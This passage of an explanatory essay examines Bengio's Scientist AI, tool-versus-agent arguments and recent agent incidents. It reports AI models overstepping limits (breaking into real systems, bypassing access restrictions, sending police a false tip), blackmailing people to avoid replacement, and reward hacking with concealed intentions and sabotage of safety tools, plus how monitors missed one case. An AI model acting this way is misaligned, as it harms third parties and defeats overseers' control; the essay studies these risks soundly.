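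To derive it, they sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are overall from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share in any band. If R_shell is one in a billion, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million when C_bad is 1,000, but the bound rises to one in ten when C_bad is 100 million.

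The proof is short. In every band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad times R_shell, so the average over all bands is too. It is harder to show that C_bad and R_shell are small, because nobody can compute either directly.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good and winning takes about 100 good moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the predictor would have to pass 10,000 harmful replies. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors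 were independent, the fraction of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

But errors in neural networks are rarely independent. One general fault, such as underrating the harm in anything phrased kindly, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues present the figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence, but the true share of dangerous predictors remains unknown. They acknowledge that such predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

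Rarity among random networks also proves little by itself. Networks that play Go well are extremely rare too, and training finds them because it rewards winning. So a great deal depends on C_bad. The argument for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. That is a good reason to expect less danger than from training that rewards results, but something that makes a network easy to train could still happen to make it more likely to be dangerous.

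Researchers could look for such correlations and disprove a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm the value. Random weights practically never produce an accurate predictor, so nobody can estimate the share of accurate predictors that are dangerous by drawing random networks and counting.

The guarantee also covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, rigged training data and agents built on top of the predictor. They measure danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so this measure misses hazards that the data do not reveal. They must assume, too, that individually acceptable answers do not add up to something harmful.

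Another gap is knowledge that the network never puts into words. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer should bring out some of this knowledge, because it has to state its reasoning in ordinary language and the probabilities of those statements affect the answer. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that a predictor might still fail to report something it could deduce, but that with enough data and computing power people could trust its confident answers. Asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, he said that the meanings of the inferred statements might drift. If "harm" came to mean something slightly different inside the network, the guardrail would estimate the probability of something other than what people mean by harm.

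### Safe but useless?

Arbital's entry also raised the worry that a pure probability estimator would lose out to rival designs because it can't direct its own thinking. Scientist AI partly addresses this by letting the Explainer and the surrounding code choose what to consider, what to look up and which programs to run, while the predictor only estimates probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful prover. Under the 2026 design, any learned component that selects tools should count as successful when it makes the predictions more accurate, regardless of its effects on the world, which would keep its search narrow.

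Tasks whose purpose is to change the world, such as running a factory, are harder because some part of the system has to choose actions by their results. Bengio and colleagues would put that part in outside code that people can audit. But that code could be as short as the "master" program that Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed, which carries out whichever action the predictor rates best. An auditor could read every line without learning what it will do, because the complexity is in the predictor's ratings.

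*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 proposal, argues that a system which never acts will also be worse at science. If people who take a supplement live longer, the supplement may help them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Without further assumptions, only an intervention can show which is true. A commenter replied that some assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects. Bengio plans for the predictor to learn from records of what people and other machines did and what followed. These records include clinical trials, so the predictor would have plenty of evidence about causes without acting itself.

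New questions still require new experiments. Bengio suggests using the predictor to estimate how much people would learn from each possible experiment, and the guardrail to reject harmful ones. This seems workable, but a laboratory would probably move faster if its AI designed, ran and learned from experiments without waiting for people or retraining. The critique also points out that the best answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent. Armstrong raised the same problem about tools. In Bengio's design, the guardrail would help only if the predictor detected the danger.

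### From guardrail to agent

The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's more modest immediate aim as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. When an agent proposed an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail alone is not enough, because every neural network makes errors and a clever agent trained separately might learn to find cases the guardrail gets wrong.

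He therefore wants to build the agent as well. One network would estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal safely and how likely it is to cause harm. It would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and training would stop the agent from exploiting areas where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. Bengio said that similar mathematics would give this agent the same kind of guarantee. The paper he and his colleagues published afterwards contains no such proof. They leave agents to future work, and warn that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure towards hidden goals. Bengio hopes to avoid this by training the agent on recorded experience.

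Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, since only the objective and the format of the data would change. But the guarantee requires training from scratch, and a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the cost. The full agent would need as much computing power as the leading companies' models, which LawZero cannot afford. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio said the agent might take years rather than months.

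This delay weakens the case for making Scientist AI the priority. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, described why some researchers prefer to patch current systems. If patches cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they reduce the risk by four times as much as a perfect method that later removes the remaining 10%. Bengio replied that people should do both. He doubts that patches will keep working, because the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested.

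So far, Scientist AI exists mostly as theory. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it lists requirements for the software that rewrites the training data but does not provide it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. Bengio plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. He also wants to retrain larger existing models and measure whether they become less deceptive without losing ability. Retraining would be cheaper than training from scratch, but it would forfeit the guarantee.

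LawZero's early experiments have shown that loss of ability will be hard to measure. When the team gave open models a little extra training on almost anything, most scored worse on standard benchmarks. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. If so, a lower score after retraining would not show that honesty had made a model less capable.

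## How agency comes back: training, competition and added software

A developer who avoids building agents for safety reasons gives up some usefulness, and competitors may not do the same. Gwern Branwen developed this worry in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents will outsell tools because no person has to approve each step. He also argues that agents will become more capable than tools because they can choose their own data, computations and experiments.

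### Why an agent might beat a tool

The economic claim relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process speeds up when only one of its steps gets faster. Suppose a trading program takes one second to choose a trade and a person takes another second to approve it. Each trade will always take at least the second needed for approval, so better software can at most double the firm's speed. If the program becomes ten times faster, a trade takes 1.1 seconds, and removing the person would then make trading eleven times faster. The incentive to remove people therefore grows as the software improves.

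Human checking of a program's choices may also come to add little. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mainly picked among the programs' suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because the program's goal, winning, is also the player's. Branwen accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents elsewhere, but he expected the pressure to persist.

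His best example for the claim about intelligence is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in those records. A simpler case shows why it helps to choose what to test next. A chemist wants to know, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a compound breaks down. Testing at random would take on the order of a thousand tests, but ten are enough if the chemist always tests the middle of the remaining range.

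Branwen added what he called a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. He acknowledged that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps.

Many of the "actions" in the essay are internal to the software, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to keep calculating, or which example to train on next. A program can make these choices for accuracy alone, like the probability estimator in Arbital's entry. Even AlphaGo's self-play affected nothing beyond a simulated board. So the claim about intelligence gives only a weak reason to expect capable systems to select their outputs for their effects on people. The economic claim is a bigger problem for nonagents, because customers pay for effects in the world.

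Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that acting contributes so much to ability. He thinks most ability comes from prediction on static data, a fixed collection of text and images that the system had no part in choosing. Language models are partial evidence for this, since they acquire most of their knowledge that way, and even Branwen called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But if a predictor already has most of the ability, a developer can turn it into an agent with comparatively little extra work.

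### Many services and no single agent

K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the contest between tools and agents was wrongly framed. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described "comprehensive AI services" as a large collection of systems, each performing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a component. Some of the services would develop new services, including better AI. The collection could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do, and improve itself as quickly, without any one system holding long-term goals. Agents would still exist, but as products for particular jobs.

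One objection is that customers will pay for integration. Someone opening a shop would rather use one system that handles the lease, stock and advertising than coordinate a dozen services. Drexler answered that AI creates value by performing tasks, and that the best way to build broad abilities is to combine focused ones, so a general agent offers "no compelling value" beyond what the services provide. He also distinguished taking part in a process from guiding and monitoring it. A person who sets a trading program's limits each morning still makes the strategic decisions without delaying trades, which answers part of Branwen's argument from Amdahl's law.

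Drexler's view of integration doesn't match the current market, where the leading companies sell general models that work as agents across many kinds of task. His view of strategy fits better, since customers mostly still decide what those agents should work on.

Another objection is that a system of services can itself act as an agent. One service measures a shop's sales, another proposes advertisements, a third publishes them, and the results go back to the first. None of the three has a long-term goal, yet together they observe, forecast, choose actions based on results, and act. Drexler replied that a system made of rational parts need not maximise a single utility function. He also argued that a service can choose its advice as Yudkowsky's planning oracle does, without having any reason to manipulate the client. But he conceded that competition might favour systems that produce "perversely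 appealing messages", and he left the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour to further study. In the shop example, whoever connects the three services creates the agent, even if each service meets its own specification.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Language models became agents in a similar way. A scaffold is ordinary software that feeds a model observations, calls it repeatedly and acts on its outputs. Suppose a user asks for a fix for a booking program that rejects 29 February.

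1. The scaffold gives the model the request and a list of permitted commands. The model outputs a command to run the program's tests.
2. The scaffold runs them and adds the result to the model's text: one test in 40 fails.
3. The model outputs a command to open the file that handles dates. The scaffold adds the contents, which show that February always has 28 days.
4. The model writes a correction. The scaffold saves it and runs the tests again, and all 40 pass.
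5. The model outputs a signal that the work is finished, and the scaffold stops.

The scaffold observes and acts, while the model supplies knowledge and forecasts. If the model has only learned to predict text, it produces the command that a programmer would probably type next, whether or not that command will fix anything. In 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google described this alternation of reasoning and action and called it ReAct. In 2023, the open-source program AutoGPT put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar loop and gave it open-ended goals. It seldom reached them because it tended to repeat itself or lose track of the task.

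Reinforcement learning supplies the missing choice by results, because it makes behaviour more likely when its results score well. Developers have the model attempt the same repair many times, test each attempt, and adjust the network to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. In July 2025 the research group Agentica published results from training an open model, Qwen3-32B, as a programming agent with a reward that depended only on whether its repairs passed the tests. The share of real software problems it solved on its first attempt rose from 23% to 42%. The starting model had already received some reward training in reasoning, so the gain came from practice as an agent.

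METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by estimating how long a task can be, in terms of the time it takes a skilled person, for a model to succeed half the time. In March 2025 its figure for the best model was about 50 minutes. In February 2026 it estimated about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide range of 6 to 98 hours because the model had solved nearly all of METR's tasks. Agents can also keep working for a long time without help. In security tests that Anthropic examined in September 2026, single runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Those times show how long the agents kept going, not whether they succeeded, and their persistence turned out to be a problem.

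### Planning out of sight

The last of Yudkowsky's four failure cases was hidden planning in a system trained by reward. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio proposed that recent misbehaviour arises in much the same way. Models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing goals. Developers then reward them for correct reasoning, for completing tasks with tools, and for answers that human raters approve of. After training, a model behaves as if the rewards were still coming, so it approximately searches for whatever would earn them. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so the search may find them even though nobody asked for them. The hypothesis implies that misbehaviour could become more severe as models become more capable.

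Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which the company's own models broke into real systems. In each one, the instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that real organisations installed. It kept writing in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated.

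To find out whether this stated belief explained the behaviour, the researchers restarted the model at various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Measurements of the network's internal activity gave weak evidence that the model sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state supported. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated.

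These experiments support the "out of sight" part of Yudkowsky's case, because a model's written reasoning can look complete but omit what controls its actions. They give less support to the idea of a hidden goal. Anthropic found that the models stayed on the assigned exercise throughout, and it found no attempts to evade oversight or coordinate with other agents. It also could not trace the behaviour to reward. Biased reasoning appeared in records of reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, and the company found no single root cause.

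The configuration error cannot be the whole explanation either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and affected real people and organisations. The developer's usual safeguards against hacking were off, as they were in the four earlier incidents, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

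Milder cases are more informative about everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

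The company judged that the effects were minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. In three of the four kinds of behaviour, the model worked around an obstacle to getting information or access. Training that rewards finished tasks would be expected to produce this habit, which requires only a step or two of planning.

A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything "destructive" (Slashdot, *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip*, 2026). A model that follows such instructions too literally could easily send a made-up tip without any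 plan or hidden aim.

Imitation may explain other misbehaviour. In earlier staged tests, Claude models threatened to blackmail people who were about to replace them. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic attributes this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and that newer models no longer do it. If this is right, the models were imitating a familiar character, as the simulator view would predict, rather than reasoning that survival was useful.

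*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a controlled experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025, provides the strongest evidence that reward can produce hidden intentions. Researchers trained a model on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. As IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes, the model began to conceal its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. If the model had become deceptive because deception earned more reward, changing the instructions should have made little difference. It had more probably learned to behave like someone who cheats, and the new instruction made cheating seem innocent.

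The evidence so far shows that models make long plans to complete assigned tasks, and that people cannot reliably read a model's motives from its reasoning. It does not show that reward has given a deployed model a lasting goal of its own. There is also some evidence against Bengio's forecast of growing severity. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

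### What to do about other people's agents

Yudkowsky asked anyone proposing a safe nonagent what it would do about somebody else's more agent-like AI. The most practical answer so far is to use nonagents as guardrails, the role Bengio has in mind for Scientist AI in the near term. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a simpler version already in use. A classifier watches for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic checks also weaken Branwen's economic argument, because they take far less time than human ones.

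In Anthropic's September tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Scientist AI's training data are meant to prevent this mistake of treating an agent's statement as a fact.

A guardrail restrains only the agents whose developers install it. Drexler thought that advanced services could reduce a range of risks from the others, and a nonagent could help people find and repair the software flaws that a hostile agent would exploit. He also recognised that the same services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

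Laws could change this competition. Branwen assumes that a company which keeps people in charge will lose to one that does not, but requiring every company to keep people in charge would remove that disadvantage. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, for example, requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee and interrupt them. In the United States, Slashdot reported in October 2026 that the White House had ordered AI companies to report security incidents, which informs the government of what agents have done but does not limit what they may do. Even a strict limit on autonomy would put the countries that adopted it at a disadvantage, because companies elsewhere could sell faster agents, and an agent on the internet can reach systems in any country.
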